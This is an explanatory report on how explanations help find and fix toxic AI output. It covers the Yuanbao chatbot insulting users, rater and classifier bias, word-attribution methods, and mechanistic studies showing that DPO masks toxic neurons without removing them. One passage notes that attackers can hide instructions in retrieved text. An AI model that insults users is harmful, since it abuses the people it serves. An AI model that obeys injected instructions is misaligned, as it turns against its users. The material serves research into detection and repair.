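# How explanations of AI outputs help find and correct toxic behaviour, and who is accountable for the harm

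## What does it mean to explain a harmful output, and who needs the explanation?

AI systems that generate text or images sometimes produce toxic output, meaning material that is abusive, hateful, threatening or sexually degrading, or that encourages serious harm. An explanation of such an output is an account of why the system produced it. Researchers build explanations by identifying the input words that most influenced the output, by examining the numbers a model computes internally, or by tracing the output to examples in the training data. Companies also publish written accounts after an incident. Developers want explanations so they can repair the system, while regulators, courts and injured people want them to establish who is accountable for the harm. An explanation that satisfies a developer may not help a court at all.

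### The layers behind a reply

In early January 2026 a user asked Yuanbao, a chatbot from the Chinese technology company Tencent, to debug and change some code. The replies included "Get lost" and called one request "dumb", according to The Star's *It's HAL out there* (2026). The user, posting as Jianghan, shared screenshots and a screen recording, and said that this happened twice within two hours and that the prompts contained nothing prohibited or sensitive. *Tencent apologizes for rude AI* (Li, 2026) translates another line as "Why are you so annoying?" Tencent apologised, said its system logs showed no evidence that a human had typed the replies, and blamed "a low-probability anomaly of the model's output".

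A harmful output can be improbable, but its low probability is not what caused it. A language model computes a probability for every possible next fragment of text, and the software around it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Yuanbao has tens of millions of users a day. If each received a single reply, an insult with a one-in-ten-million chance would still appear daily. An explanation needs to cover why an insult had any appreciable chance of following a request about code, and why nothing stopped it before it reached the screen.

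One possible source of an explanation is the training data, the huge body of text from which the model learned to predict words. If that text includes many forum threads in which programmers are rude to beginners, a rude reply is a likely continuation of a request for debugging help. Developers often filter the data for this reason. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 29 papers that used a single automatic scorer, Google's Perspective, to filter text for building language models.

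The model stores what it learned in its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into probabilities. A developer can't read an instruction such as "insult the user" in these numbers, so one who suspects that the weights caused an insult has to run experiments to find which internal computations led to it.

Fine-tuning adjusts those weights by training the model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Companies use it and related methods to turn a raw text predictor into a polite assistant. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report for that model, describes reinforcement learning (training by reward) that helps the model follow the company's policies. Such training can include few examples of some situations, and badly chosen examples can make a model worse.

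The texts the model reads at the moment of use come next. The system prompt contains the standing instructions a company places before the user's message, so a careless line there affects every conversation at once. xAI blamed such instructions when its chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages in July 2025. Retrieved text is what the system fetches while it works, such as web pages or files, and an attacker can hide instructions in it. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6 Astra withstood 99.79% of such attacks, up from 96.23%.

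The user's message and the conversation so far can also trigger abuse. In January, Tencent ruled this out and called the incident a malfunction unrelated to user actions, as TechNode reported in *Tencent probes abusive language incident involving Yuanbao AI assistant* (2026). In February, a man in Xi'an asked Yuanbao for a festive New Year image, revised the request several times, and got an obscenity about his mother where the greeting should have been. This time Tencent blamed "abnormal outputs during multi-turn interactions", according to TechNode's *Tencent apologizes after AI tool Yuanbao uses offensive language toward user* (2026). That explanation gives engineers a condition under which they could try to reproduce the fault, a long exchange with repeated corrections.

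The last layer is the output filter, a separate program that checks a reply before or while the user sees it. OpenAI says it scans certain conversations with its GPT-5.6 models and blocks unsafe outputs in real time. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* also describes detection after the fact. An insult that reaches the screen therefore needs two explanations, one of why the model generated it and one of why no filter caught it.

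A harmful reply can have causes in several layers at once. Rude forum threads may have taught the model the insult, fine-tuning may have failed to suppress it, a long session may have triggered it and a filter may have let it through. Changing any one of these might have prevented the reply, so which one people call "the cause" depends partly on what they can change. The layers may also belong to different organisations. The provider develops a model or system and puts it on the market, while the deployer uses it under its own authority. For example, Tencent's Yuanbao offers both Tencent's own Hunyuan model and R1, a model from another company, DeepSeek.

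### What counts as toxic

An explanation of why an output was toxic assumes that it was toxic, which depends on the definition used. "Get lost" is toxic under the best-known definition, from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, which covers any "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" likely to make people leave a discussion. But it is not hate speech, which attacks people for characteristics such as race or religion. AI companies define their own categories. OpenAI merged "hate" and "harassment" into one category in its report on GPT-5.5 Instant because the two overlapped. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* presents models that classify content against whatever written policy the operator supplies.

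For most of the past decade, researchers measured toxicity with a classifier, a program that scores text automatically, usually Jigsaw's Perspective API. It handled 500 million requests a day at its peak and closes on December 31, 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Its scores are easy to misread. *Tracing "Toxicity" Through Code* (2023) traced them back through the software to human ratings. Between three and ten paid raters read each training comment, and if six out of ten called it toxic, its label was 0.6. According to Jigsaw's documentation, a higher score means that readers are more likely to perceive a comment as toxic, so a comment that scores 0.9 is not necessarily nastier than one that scores 0.7.

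Even that reading is questionable, because Jigsaw normalised the scores against a dataset that was half toxic, unlike any real forum. Hartmann and colleagues also note that Perspective scored each text without its conversation, so the same words got the same score whether friends or enemies exchanged them. They add that Jigsaw retrained the model without a public record of versions. When other researchers rescored a standard set of prompts with a later version, the number labelled toxic fell by 49%, and a published ranking of 37 language models changed order.

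Developers check classifiers against human raters' labels, but raters disagree. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026), a statistical study of polarised toxicity and hate-speech labels, found that raters' ethnicity and gender were consistent sources of the split. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), on posts about US elections, found that raters' characteristics had detectable but generally small effects. The link between a rater's political ideology and the hate-speech label was 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1. Both findings can be true, because raters can split sharply over posts about one group even if the effect across all posts is weak. Raters who hold negative beliefs about a group are less likely to label attacks on it as hateful, which *A Scalable Multi Task Learning Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements* (2026) cites as a reason not to settle labels by majority vote. Asking only the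 targeted group is not enough either, because its members also differ among themselves, as *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) stresses in its discussion of slurs that communities have reclaimed.

A newer method gives the job to a second language model. For GPT-5, OpenAI had grading models check whether each answer broke the company's policies. These judges also make systematic errors. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026) compared model judgements with crowd labels on 1.25 million news comments. Of the comments the crowd considered harmless, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 12% of those without the word "you" and 51% of those that used it four or more times. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10%, respectively. Haiku labelled "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but changed the label when "they" replaced "you". The bias did not appear in the chatbot dialogues that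 Yue and Vance tested, so it may not distort scores for replies like Yuanbao's. Their more general finding, that a judge can agree well with people overall and still err systematically on one kind of text, does apply to such replies.

### Transparency, explanation and accountability

Transparency means making information about a system available to someone outside the team that runs it. Jigsaw was more transparent than most companies. It published descriptions of its models, advice on thresholds and partial technical documentation, but it did not document who the raters were or how they had worked. Outsiders could therefore show with measurements that Perspective treated some groups' language worse than others', but the information they had was not enough to explain why.

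Accountability concerns organisations and people, and its standard definition comes from the study of government. Mark Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines it as "a relationship between an actor and a forum". The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist. The obligation may be informal, and the consequences may range from a fine to bad publicity, but Bovens argues that without the possibility of consequences an actor is merely providing information. Transparency alone does not meet this definition because it need not involve scrutiny by anyone in particular. Bovens was writing about the institutions of the European Union, but his definition applies fairly easily to companies too.

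Tencent's response to Jianghan is a borderline case of accountability. The company answered under public pressure, in the comments below the original post, and the bad press was a kind of consequence. But Tencent chose what to disclose, and commenters had no power to demand the logs.

Accountability needs explanations, since a forum has to establish what happened before it can judge. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes the scholar Olsen as saying that the process involves "establishing facts and assigning causality and responsibility". But Bovens's actor has to explain its conduct, and even a perfect account of the computations that produced "Get lost" would not show what tests Tencent had run before release, whether it had seen earlier complaints or why its filter missed the reply. A forum can also find that a company tested carelessly even if nobody knows which weights caused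 the harmful output.

### Three tests of an explanation

Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a doctoral thesis from Copenhagen, separates three qualities. Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches the process that produced the output. Plausibility is how convincing and understandable it seems to people, whether or not it is faithful. Usefulness, which Sun calls utility, is whether it helps someone reach a goal, such as deciding correctly when to rely on the system. (Some researchers also use "faithfulness" for how well an answer sticks to the user's input, as *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) points out. That is a different matter.)

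Suppose Jianghan had asked Yuanbao why it was so rude, and the chatbot had replied that it had picked up bad manners from programming forums. Most people would find this explanation plausible, but it could be wrong, because the model would have generated it the same way it generated the insult, by predicting likely text. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that language models' explanations of themselves are generally "plausible by default", and that most evaluations check only for plausibility. A complete record of every multiplication behind the insult would be faithful, but nobody could read it.

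In measurements, too, an explanation that does well on one of these qualities may do less well on another. Sun compared several ways of highlighting the parts of an input that mattered to a model. Highlighting pairs of related phrases did best on most measures, but there was a trade-off between one measure of faithfulness and agreement with the words that human annotators had picked. In another of Sun's experiments, highlights that scored well on faithfulness still did not reliably show whether a model had used the documents it was given. Nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly, so how to test faithfulness remains an open problem.

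### Five audiences

The developer needs an explanation to repair the system. Faithfulness matters most here, because a repair aimed at the wrong cause wastes effort and may hide the fault. Jigsaw handled one such repair fairly well. Users found that Perspective gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay Black woman". Jigsaw traced the error to training data with too few harmless comments that mentioned such identities, and built a new version of the model to reduce the bias. The explanation "a low-probability anomaly" gives an engineer no comparable cause to work on. Yuanbao's relapse in February may have had a separate cause, or the January repair may have missed a cause common to both failures.

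A content moderator has to decide, often quickly, whether a particular text stays up. The moderator needs to know which rule the text might break and which words or circumstances suggest that it does, not the state of the model's weights. This matters most in cases that classifiers handle badly. Perspective, for example, is known to label replies that argue against hate as hateful and to flag reclaimed slurs. An explanation that only highlights the slur would tend to confirm the mistake.

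Users need grounds to contest what happened, whether a chatbot abused them or a filter removed something they wrote. In the Yuanbao case, people on Chinese social media speculated that a human had written the insults. Tencent denied this and said the user was not to blame, but people had only the company's word for it. Jianghan's own evidence was screenshots and a recording. An explanation helps a user most when it is specific enough to compare with such records.

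Bovens counts supervisory agencies among the forums to which officials must answer. A regulator of AI companies would similarly need to check whether a company's claims hold across many outputs and over time. Published scores are of limited use for this. OpenAI warns that results from earlier system cards are generally not comparable with new ones, because its policies, graders and datasets change. It also runs its main safety tests on the model without the surrounding filters, so the scores describe the model and not the product people use. To explain an incident, a regulator would need to know which model version, system prompt and filter were running when it happened.

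A court has to decide whether a particular party is liable for a past harm. The division between layers matters a good deal here because each layer involves different decisions. If the insult came from R1, it might have resulted from DeepSeek's training, from instructions that Tencent added or from Tencent's failure to install a filter. A judge needs evidence that connects something a company did or failed to do with the injury, and the other side must be able to challenge that evidence. A complete account of the model's computation would probably be more than a judge could use.

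## Can highlighted words show why a toxicity filter made a mistake?

One way to explain a toxicity filter's mistake is to find which words raised the toxicity score. A word's contribution to the score is called its attribution, and software usually shows it as a highlight, with a stronger colour for a larger contribution. Moderators can read these highlights quickly. Outsiders can produce them too, because some methods only require sending texts to the filter and seeing the scores.

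### How a word gets its score

The simplest method is to delete a word, or replace it with a neutral placeholder, and measure how far the toxicity score falls. But the altered text may be unlike anything in the filter's training data, in which case its score may not mean much.

Gradient methods require access to the filter's internals. The filter represents each word as a list of numbers, and the gradient measures how much the score would change if those numbers changed slightly. When the score is close to its maximum, slight changes barely affect it, so even an important word can have a small gradient. Integrated Gradients avoids this problem by starting from a blank input, moving towards the real text in small steps and adding up the gradients along the way.

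LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) makes many copies of the text with random words missing and records the filter's score for each. It then fits a simple formula to these scores, in which every word adds or subtracts a fixed amount. The formula approximates the filter only for texts close to the original.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. In a toxicity filter, the words are the players and the rise in the toxicity score is the winnings. Suppose a filter flags the harmless comment "My gay neighbours are loud". We call "gay" word A and "loud" word B, and keep the other words in place throughout. The scores in this example are invented.

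| Words present | Invented score |
|---|---|
| Neither A nor B | 0.05 |
| A only | 0.45 |
| B only | 0.10 |
| Both | 0.60 |

A word's Shapley value is its average gain over all possible orders of adding the words. If A comes first, it adds 0.40 and B then adds 0.15. If B comes first, it adds 0.05 and A then adds 0.50. A's value is therefore 0.45 and B's is 0.10, which add up to the 0.55 rise from 0.05 to 0.60.

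Deletion gives different answers for the same filter. Removing A from the full comment lowers the score by 0.50, and removing B lowers it by 0.15. These drops add up to 0.65, which is more than the whole rise because 0.10 of the score appears only when both words are present. Deletion counts that 0.10 twice, while the Shapley method splits it evenly between the two words.

With 23 words there are more than eight million combinations, so SHAP, the usual software for this method, estimates the values from a sample.

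A person has to judge whether the highlighted word is a legitimate reason for the score, because the mistake can't be identified from these numbers alone. If word A had been an insult, the same 0.45 would have been a good reason to flag the comment.

### Filters that react to the name of a group

Jigsaw set out to repair a classifier that gave "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high toxicity score. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2018) describe in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* how they had trained it on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but in only 0.5% of comments overall. If about a tenth of the training comments were toxic, as in the test set, then more than half of those containing "gay" were toxic, and treating the word as a sign of toxicity would usually have given the right answer.

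To measure the bias, the researchers put different identity terms into the same template sentences, half of them toxic, and compared the error rates. They then added 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles that contained the worst-affected terms. Their measure of how unevenly false alarms fell across the terms dropped by less than a third, from 74.13 to 52.94, with almost no change in the classifier's overall quality. Adding the same number of random Wikipedia passages didn't help (77.72), so the improvement came from the choice of examples.

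The problem persisted after this repair. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) audited five commercial filters, from OpenAI, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Jigsaw, using queries sent in 2024. They had no access to the filters' internals, so they masked words in misclassified texts and used the resulting scores to estimate each word's contribution, known as its Shapley value. This took more than a million queries. "Gay" and "jews" were among the words that contributed most to OpenAI's false alarms. For Google, 26 of the top 50 words were identity terms. In one test of 400 texts about Jewish people, half of them harmless, Google's filter labelled 385 toxic.

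The auditors also ran a swap test, replacing the name of a marginalised group with that of a dominant one and leaving the rest of the sentence unchanged. Most marginalised groups' names produced higher toxicity scores than their dominant counterparts. The effect was strongest for LGBTQIA+ terms, while Latinx terms mostly scored lower than their counterpart. A swap test is stronger evidence than a highlight because it directly measures how the name changes the score.

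Such swaps can also test the highlights themselves. *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) did this for 16 variants of word-level attribution. In one comparison, a small language model, Qwen3-4B, classified 4,000 comments that mentioned race. In the half of its decisions with the largest attributions on the group's name, swapping the group changed the model's probability by 5.02 percentage points on average, against 0.09 points in the other half. Asking the model whether its decisions relied on bias worked far worse. It flagged only 86 decisions, and those were less biased on average than the rest.

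Highlights did not help choose the fairest of several models. None of the highlighting methods consistently matched a simple test that swaps the names in a sample of comments and compares the scores. The swap test also often takes less computation. So highlights can help a developer find suspect decisions within one filter, but the swap test is better for deciding which filter to buy.

### Dialect bias

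A filter can also penalise how a group writes, even when the text doesn't mention the group. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, tested Perspective on pairs of sentences with the same meaning. "I saw him yesterday" scored 6% for toxicity, while "I saw his ass yesterday", a harmless phrase in African American English, scored 95%. As with a reclaimed slur, highlighting "ass" would tend to make the mistake look correct to a moderator who doesn't know the dialect.

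Sap and colleagues also trained a classifier on a widely used set of labelled tweets. Among tweets the dataset labelled inoffensive, the classifier marked 46.3% of those in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in English associated with white users. The dataset's labels were themselves doubtful. When new raters judged 1,351 tweets, telling them a tweet's likely dialect lowered the average rating of African American English tweets from 0.55 to 0.44, on a scale where 1 means offensive to someone. Three quarters of the raters were white, so other raters might have responded differently.

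This makes bias against a dialect harder to fix than bias against group names. Jigsaw could find harmless sentences containing "gay" in an encyclopedia, but a dataset whose raters misread a dialect needs new labels. A filter that reproduced the old labels perfectly would still be biased, and its developers would count none of its biased decisions as errors. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, warned that such systems may discriminate against people who are often the targets of abuse. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, still found the bias in toxic-bert, a widely used open model. It scored African American English 1.8 times higher on average than standard American English for toxicity, and 8.8 times higher for "identity hate".

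### Training filters on better reasons

If a filter relies on the wrong words, developers can try to train it to rely on the right ones. Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020), in *HateXplain*, collected 20,148 posts from Twitter and the social network Gab. Three paid workers labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal. For posts that the majority found hateful or offensive, workers also marked the words that justified the label, usually five or six out of about 23. The researchers trained some models on the labels alone. They trained others on the marked words too, by pushing each model's attention (weights that set how much it draws on each word) towards those words.

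Training on the words people had marked raised the accuracy of BERT, the best model tested, from 69.0% to 69.8%. That is about 15 more correct posts in a test set of some 1,900, which could easily be chance. The effect on bias was larger. A score for how well the model tells toxic posts from normal ones that mention the same community rose from 0.762 to 0.807, where 1 is perfect. But the model's highlights did not become more like people's, and the overlap between the words LIME highlighted and the words people had marked fell slightly, from 0.468 to 0.452.

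The human marks are also a questionable standard. In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025), a newer model disagreed with 597 of 1,922 HateXplain labels. Two researchers reviewed those posts and judged 335 cases problematic, including posts labelled normal that contained derogatory language about a group. They reviewed only the disagreements, so they could not catch bad labels that the model had learned to repeat. There are few alternatives to HateXplain, even in English. *X-MuTeST* (2026) adds word-level marks for Hindi and Telugu and reports no known earlier dataset of this kind for those languages.

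Wang and colleagues tried a method that needs no human marks, penalising the model during training for large attributions on group names. This consistently narrowed the gaps between groups in how often the filter missed abuse, usually with little loss of accuracy. The standard fixes they compared, such as rebalancing the data or adding copies with the groups swapped, each improved some measures of bias and worsened others.

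A penalty of this kind might leave the model biased but stop the highlights from showing it. Wang and colleagues found that this depended on how the highlights were produced. Highlights based on attention became much worse at finding biased decisions, especially when the training had also used attention, while deletion and several gradient methods still worked. An auditor would therefore do well to ask which attribution method the developer used for the penalty, and to use a different one.

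### A 2026 test of highlights as a diagnostic tool

Most of this work looks for bias against particular groups. In *Beyond Accuracy* (March 2026), Dhara and Sheth asked more generally how the highlighted words differ between a filter's correct decisions and its mistakes. They trained RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, on 20,000 comments from news websites and tested it on 4,000 others. They then used SHAP and Integrated Gradients to highlight words in selected comments that the model had classified correctly or incorrectly.

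The filter was right about 94% of the test comments, but a filter that never flagged anything would have scored 92%, because only 316 of the comments were toxic. The filter missed 120 of those (38%) and wrongly flagged 118 harmless comments (3% of the harmless ones). On this data, it was therefore much more likely to miss a given toxic comment than to flag a given harmless one, although Dhara and Sheth take the similar counts as a sign that it isn't biased towards either kind of error.

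For correctly flagged abuse, SHAP put most of the weight on a few explicit insults. In false alarms, the weight was often on a single negative or political word, as in a sarcastic comment about Hillary Clinton looking down on the "deplorable masses". When the filter missed indirect abuse, the attributions were weak and scattered. A moderator could use these patterns as a rough guide and be suspicious of a flag that depends on one political word.

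Integrated Gradients spread the weight over more words. Dhara and Sheth interpret this as greater sensitivity to context, but their example casts doubt on this. For a comment that the filter correctly passed as harmless, the highest-scoring words included "away", "war", "to" and "http". A moderator would probably learn little from that list, and the researchers acknowledge that such diffuse explanations are harder to interpret.

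They conclude that explanations are a tool for transparency and diagnosis, not a way to raise performance. The claim about diagnosis has some support, but only from hand-picked cases in which the filter was confident, and they did not measure the explanations' faithfulness or involve moderators. The claim about performance is more a statement of purpose than a finding, because they never used the explanations to change the filter. Wang and colleagues did use attributions in training, and reduced bias that way.

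### What highlights leave out

Two methods can highlight different words in the same comment, and so can two versions of one method. A gradient method produces a list of numbers for each word, which the software has to combine into one score. Wang and colleagues found that averaging the numbers worked much worse for spotting biased decisions than measuring the list's overall size. The best method also varied by model, with deletion ahead for BERT and gradients ahead for Qwen3-4B. A company that shows a user one set of highlights has already made these choices, and different ones might have highlighted another word.

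Highlighting single words also works poorly when meaning depends on how words combine. In the invented example, the extra 0.10 that arises only when both words are present is hidden in their separate scores. The paired highlights that Sun compared with single words would show that 0.10 separately, but there are many more pairs than words to inspect.

Implied hate often contains no word to highlight. Hartmann and colleagues tested the commercial filters on ToxiGen, a partly machine-generated collection of such statements. One statement ties a person's worth to the amount of melanin in their skin. Perspective missed 75% of the hateful texts and wrongly flagged only 1% of the harmless ones. Across the filters, the words that lowered toxicity scores were often positive ones, such as "lucky" and "health". Highlighting these words is useful, but it can't show the real failure, which is that the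 filters did not work out what the sentences implied.

Hartmann and colleagues also sorted a sample of the errors by cause and attributed roughly a fifth to a quarter of the misses to implied hate. They used the highlights to help decide the causes. When a neutral sentence triggered a false alarm and only the group's name was highlighted, they attributed the error to bias against that group. The counts are only as reliable as the highlights, so the swap test is better evidence of that bias.

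Context outside the message is an even harder problem, because a filter that scores each text alone, as Perspective did, gives the same words the same score and the same highlights in every context. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) gives the example of "don't tell your mum about our chats", which an unknown adult might send to a 13-year-old, or an older sibling might send about a surprise present.

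Current filters have trouble telling harmful from harmless uses of a word even when the context is in the sentence. Sabadin and colleagues tested five open systems in eleven languages, from a keyword list to two recent language models built for moderation. They used pairs such as an insult containing "queer" and the sentence "We fought hard for queer rights". In 51 of 55 combinations of system and language, the system separated harmful from harmless uses less well than a single native speaker would. More capable systems did better in nine of the languages but stayed near chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin letters.

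A highlight shows which words a filter is sensitive to, but not how it became sensitive to them. If "gay" is highlighted in a harmless comment, the training data may have contained too few harmless uses of the word, or raters may have labelled harmless uses as toxic. The highlight could be the same in both cases, although the first problem requires more examples and the second requires new labels. Dixon and colleagues found the cause in their case by counting words in the training data, and Sap and colleagues found theirs by having people rate the tweets again. Both methods require access to the training data, so an outside auditor who can only query the filter cannot use them.

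## Where inside a language model does toxic language come from?

A toxicity filter only scores the text that a language model writes. If developers knew which parts of the model make an insult likely, they might be able to repair those parts directly. Researchers looking for these parts need to read and change the model's weights, so they mostly work on small open models. Their findings may not hold for the largest commercial chatbots.

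### How a model adds up its next word

OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019. It is a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. It splits text into fragments, usually words or parts of words, and processes them in a stack of layers. Much of this research uses the medium-sized version, which has 24 layers.

The model keeps a state for each fragment, which is a list of 1,024 numbers. Every layer computes new lists of the same length and adds them to the state. After the last layer, the model compares the state with a stored list for every fragment in its vocabulary, and the best matches become the most probable next fragments.

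Such a list is called a vector and can be pictured as an arrow. To compare two vectors, the model multiplies their matching entries and adds up the results. This total, called the dot product, is positive when the arrows point in similar directions, zero when they are at right angles and negative when they point in opposite directions.

Two kinds of component add to the state. Attention heads bring in information from earlier in the text. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a block of neurons, 4,096 of them in each layer of GPT-2 medium. A neuron has two vectors that stay fixed after training, a key and a value. The dot product of the key and the current state determines the neuron's activation, which is high when the two match well. The neuron multiplies its value vector by this activation and adds the result to the state. Altogether, the MLP in one layer adds

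m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + m₄₀₉₆v₄₀₉₆

where each v is a neuron's value vector and each m is its activation for the text at hand.

A value vector has the same length as the vectors for words in the vocabulary, so researchers can compare them directly. When a neuron is active, it makes the words that best match its value vector more likely. For example, one neuron in layer 12 of GPT-2 promotes "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant". This interpretation is approximate because later layers also respond to what the neuron adds.

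### Toxic vectors in GPT-2

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, searched GPT-2 for neurons that promote toxic language. They started with a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal numbers as input instead of its text. The probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results, and a high total counts as toxic. The weights form a vector that points in a "toxic direction". The researchers trained the probe on Jigsaw's collection of 561,808 labelled comments, and it correctly classified 94% of the comments they had kept out of training.

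A probe's accuracy shows that the state contains information about toxicity, but the model might not use that information when it writes. Lee and colleagues therefore looked for value vectors pointing in nearly the same direction as the probe. They measured this by cosine similarity, the dot product adjusted for length, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and −1 for vectors in opposite directions. Among the closest matches, one vector promoted swear words along with "garbage" and "trash", another promoted "idiots", "stupid" and "smug", and a third promoted "disgrace", "shameful" and "coward".

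To test whether these vectors affect the output, the researchers gave GPT-2 1,199 prompts known to elicit extremely toxic text. As the model wrote, they subtracted one vector from its last-layer state, a technique called steering. Subtracting a single neuron's value vector lowered the average Perspective score from 0.453 to 0.305, and subtracting the probe lowered it to 0.245. After the phrase "You are such a piece of", the steered model continued with "work". Steering also made the model slightly worse at predicting ordinary text, as measured by perplexity, which rose from 21.7 to about 23.5.

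The experiment shows that these directions can make GPT-2 more or less abusive. But Jigsaw determined what counted as abusive, because the probe was trained on its labels and its classifier scored the results. If the labels mark harmless uses of "gay" as toxic, the toxic direction probably reflects the same error.

### What training on pairs of answers changes

The main purpose of the study was to find out how fine-tuning makes a model politer. The researchers used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one better and one worse. DPO compares the model in training with a frozen copy of the original. For each answer, it calculates how much more or less probable the answer has become:

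gap = log(new ÷ old probability of the better answer) − log(new ÷ old probability of the worse answer)

Training adjusts the weights to widen this gap. If the better answer has become twice as probable and the worse one half as probable, the gap is log 4. The comparison with the frozen copy also discourages large changes from what the model originally learned.

Lee and colleagues built 24,576 pairs of continuations from Wikipedia sentences. In each pair, the better continuation was GPT-2's ordinary one, and the worse was one they had pushed towards toxicity with the probe. The model stopped improving after about 6,000 training pairs. By then its average toxicity score had fallen from 0.453 to 0.208, a larger drop than steering had achieved at a similar perplexity.

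The weights had hardly changed. Every set of weights, including the toxic value vectors, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version. But the toxic neurons' activation had fallen. According to Lee and colleagues, tiny changes in earlier layers added up to an offset, a consistent shift in the running state. The shifted state no longer matched the toxic neurons' keys, so these neurons added less to the output.

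Most of the shift came from thousands of tiny contributions by nearly inactive neurons. In GPT-2, an inactive neuron usually has a small negative activation rather than zero, so it adds a little of the reverse of its value vector. DPO had moved many value vectors slightly in the direction opposite to the offset, and the negative activations reversed these changes, so they added to the offset.

On this account, DPO bypasses the toxic vectors without removing them. The researchers restored the toxic output to roughly its original level without retraining the model, which confirmed that the capacity for toxicity remained. Their finding helped explain why users can sometimes get abuse out of a safety-trained model, and several later detoxification methods are based on it.

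### Did the toxic neurons explain the improvement?

The toxic neurons became less active after DPO, and steering against a toxic vector made the text milder, but neither result shows how much of DPO's effect came through those neurons. Yang, Sondej and colleagues measured this in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024), using GPT-2 and three newer models, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B. Andrew Lee, who led the earlier study, was one of the researchers.

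The researchers used activation patching, which copies activations from one version of a model into another to see what difference they make. In each pre-DPO model, they set the toxic neurons to their average activations after DPO and let everything else run as usual. If lower activations in these neurons fully explained DPO's effect, the patched model would produce about as little toxic language as the DPO-trained one.

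In GPT-2, DPO lowered the average toxicity score from 0.545 to 0.210. These scores come from the Detoxify classifier, so they are not comparable with the Perspective scores. Patching the 256 neurons closest to the toxic direction lowered the score only to 0.465, achieving 24% of DPO's reduction. The share was 16.5% in Mistral, 3% in Llama and 2.5% in Gemma. Yang and colleagues put toxic neurons at fewer than 0.05% of all MLP neurons, but 256 neurons are about 0.26% of the total in GPT-2, which is still a tiny fraction.

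Most of the effect was spread over the rest of the network. DPO slightly changed the activations of all the neurons. Between 52% and 58% of them pushed the state less in the toxic direction than before, and the rest pushed it further that way. The reductions outweighed the increases. Some of the reduction came from "anti-toxic" neurons, whose value vectors point away from the toxic direction and whose activations rose.

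The researchers sorted the neurons behind the reduction into four groups, according to whether the value vector points towards or away from toxicity and whether the activation is positive or negative. Patching all four groups reduced GPT-2's toxicity to 0.139, lower than DPO did, and Llama's to 0.278, compared with 0.241 for DPO. These results are less impressive because the groups contain every neuron whose contribution to toxicity had fallen, which in Llama is 239,460 neurons, more than half the total.

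A better test of the account used no information from the DPO-trained models. Yang and colleagues changed the activations of 55% of the neurons by 1%, down or up depending on the direction of each neuron's value vector. Toxicity scores were as low as DPO's or lower in all four models, although the models became slightly worse at reproducing the real continuations of Wikipedia sentences. So the account can be used to predict what kind of change works, even though it does not identify a particular place in the network.

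The two accounts differ partly because steering shows what a vector can do at a strength the researchers choose, whereas patching shows what the neurons contributed at the strength DPO gave them. The original explanation also fits best in GPT-2, the model it came from, because the toxic neurons' share was highest there. Both studies found that DPO hardly changes the value vectors, and Yang and colleagues also conclude that it only thinly masks harmful capabilities.

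In their patching experiments, the researchers used average activations over all the prompts, which could hide a neuron that matters only for one type of insult. They also measured toxicity along only one direction. When they tried three directions in GPT-2, the same neuron could be toxic along one and anti-toxic along another, so neurons could no longer be sorted consistently into the four groups. They suggest sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into many features, as another way to trace what changes.

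More recent work suggests the pattern isn't limited to toxicity. In *Direct Hidden-State Alignment*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) switched off model components one at a time and measured whether the preferred behaviour became more or less likely. Their tasks were answering questions from supplied documents, controlling the sentiment of film reviews and writing summaries. DPO rearranged the components' effects and could weaken effects that worked against the preferred behaviour, but some persisted.

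### Removing a whole subspace

If toxicity is spread so widely, deleting a few vectors should do little to reduce it. In *Projecting Out the Malice*, Duan, Yin and colleagues (2026) silenced the 500 most toxic vectors, and toxicity scores fell by only 0.08 in GPT-2 and 0.04 in Qwen3-0.6B, a small model from Alibaba. One reason is that a neuron with a negative activation adds the reverse of its value vector. In Qwen3, some value vectors promote a harmless jumble of word fragments, but their reverse promotes swear words. The remaining neurons can therefore combine to produce the same insult.

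The researchers concluded that a repair has to remove a subspace, which contains every combination of a few directions. (Combining two different directions, for example, gives a flat plane.) They built on ProFS, a method that Uppaal, He and colleagues introduced in *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised variant of DPO* (2024). ProFS runs pairs of toxic and harmless sentences through a model, subtracts one set of activations from the other, and finds the main directions in which they differ. It then removes those directions from the MLP weights, separately in each layer.

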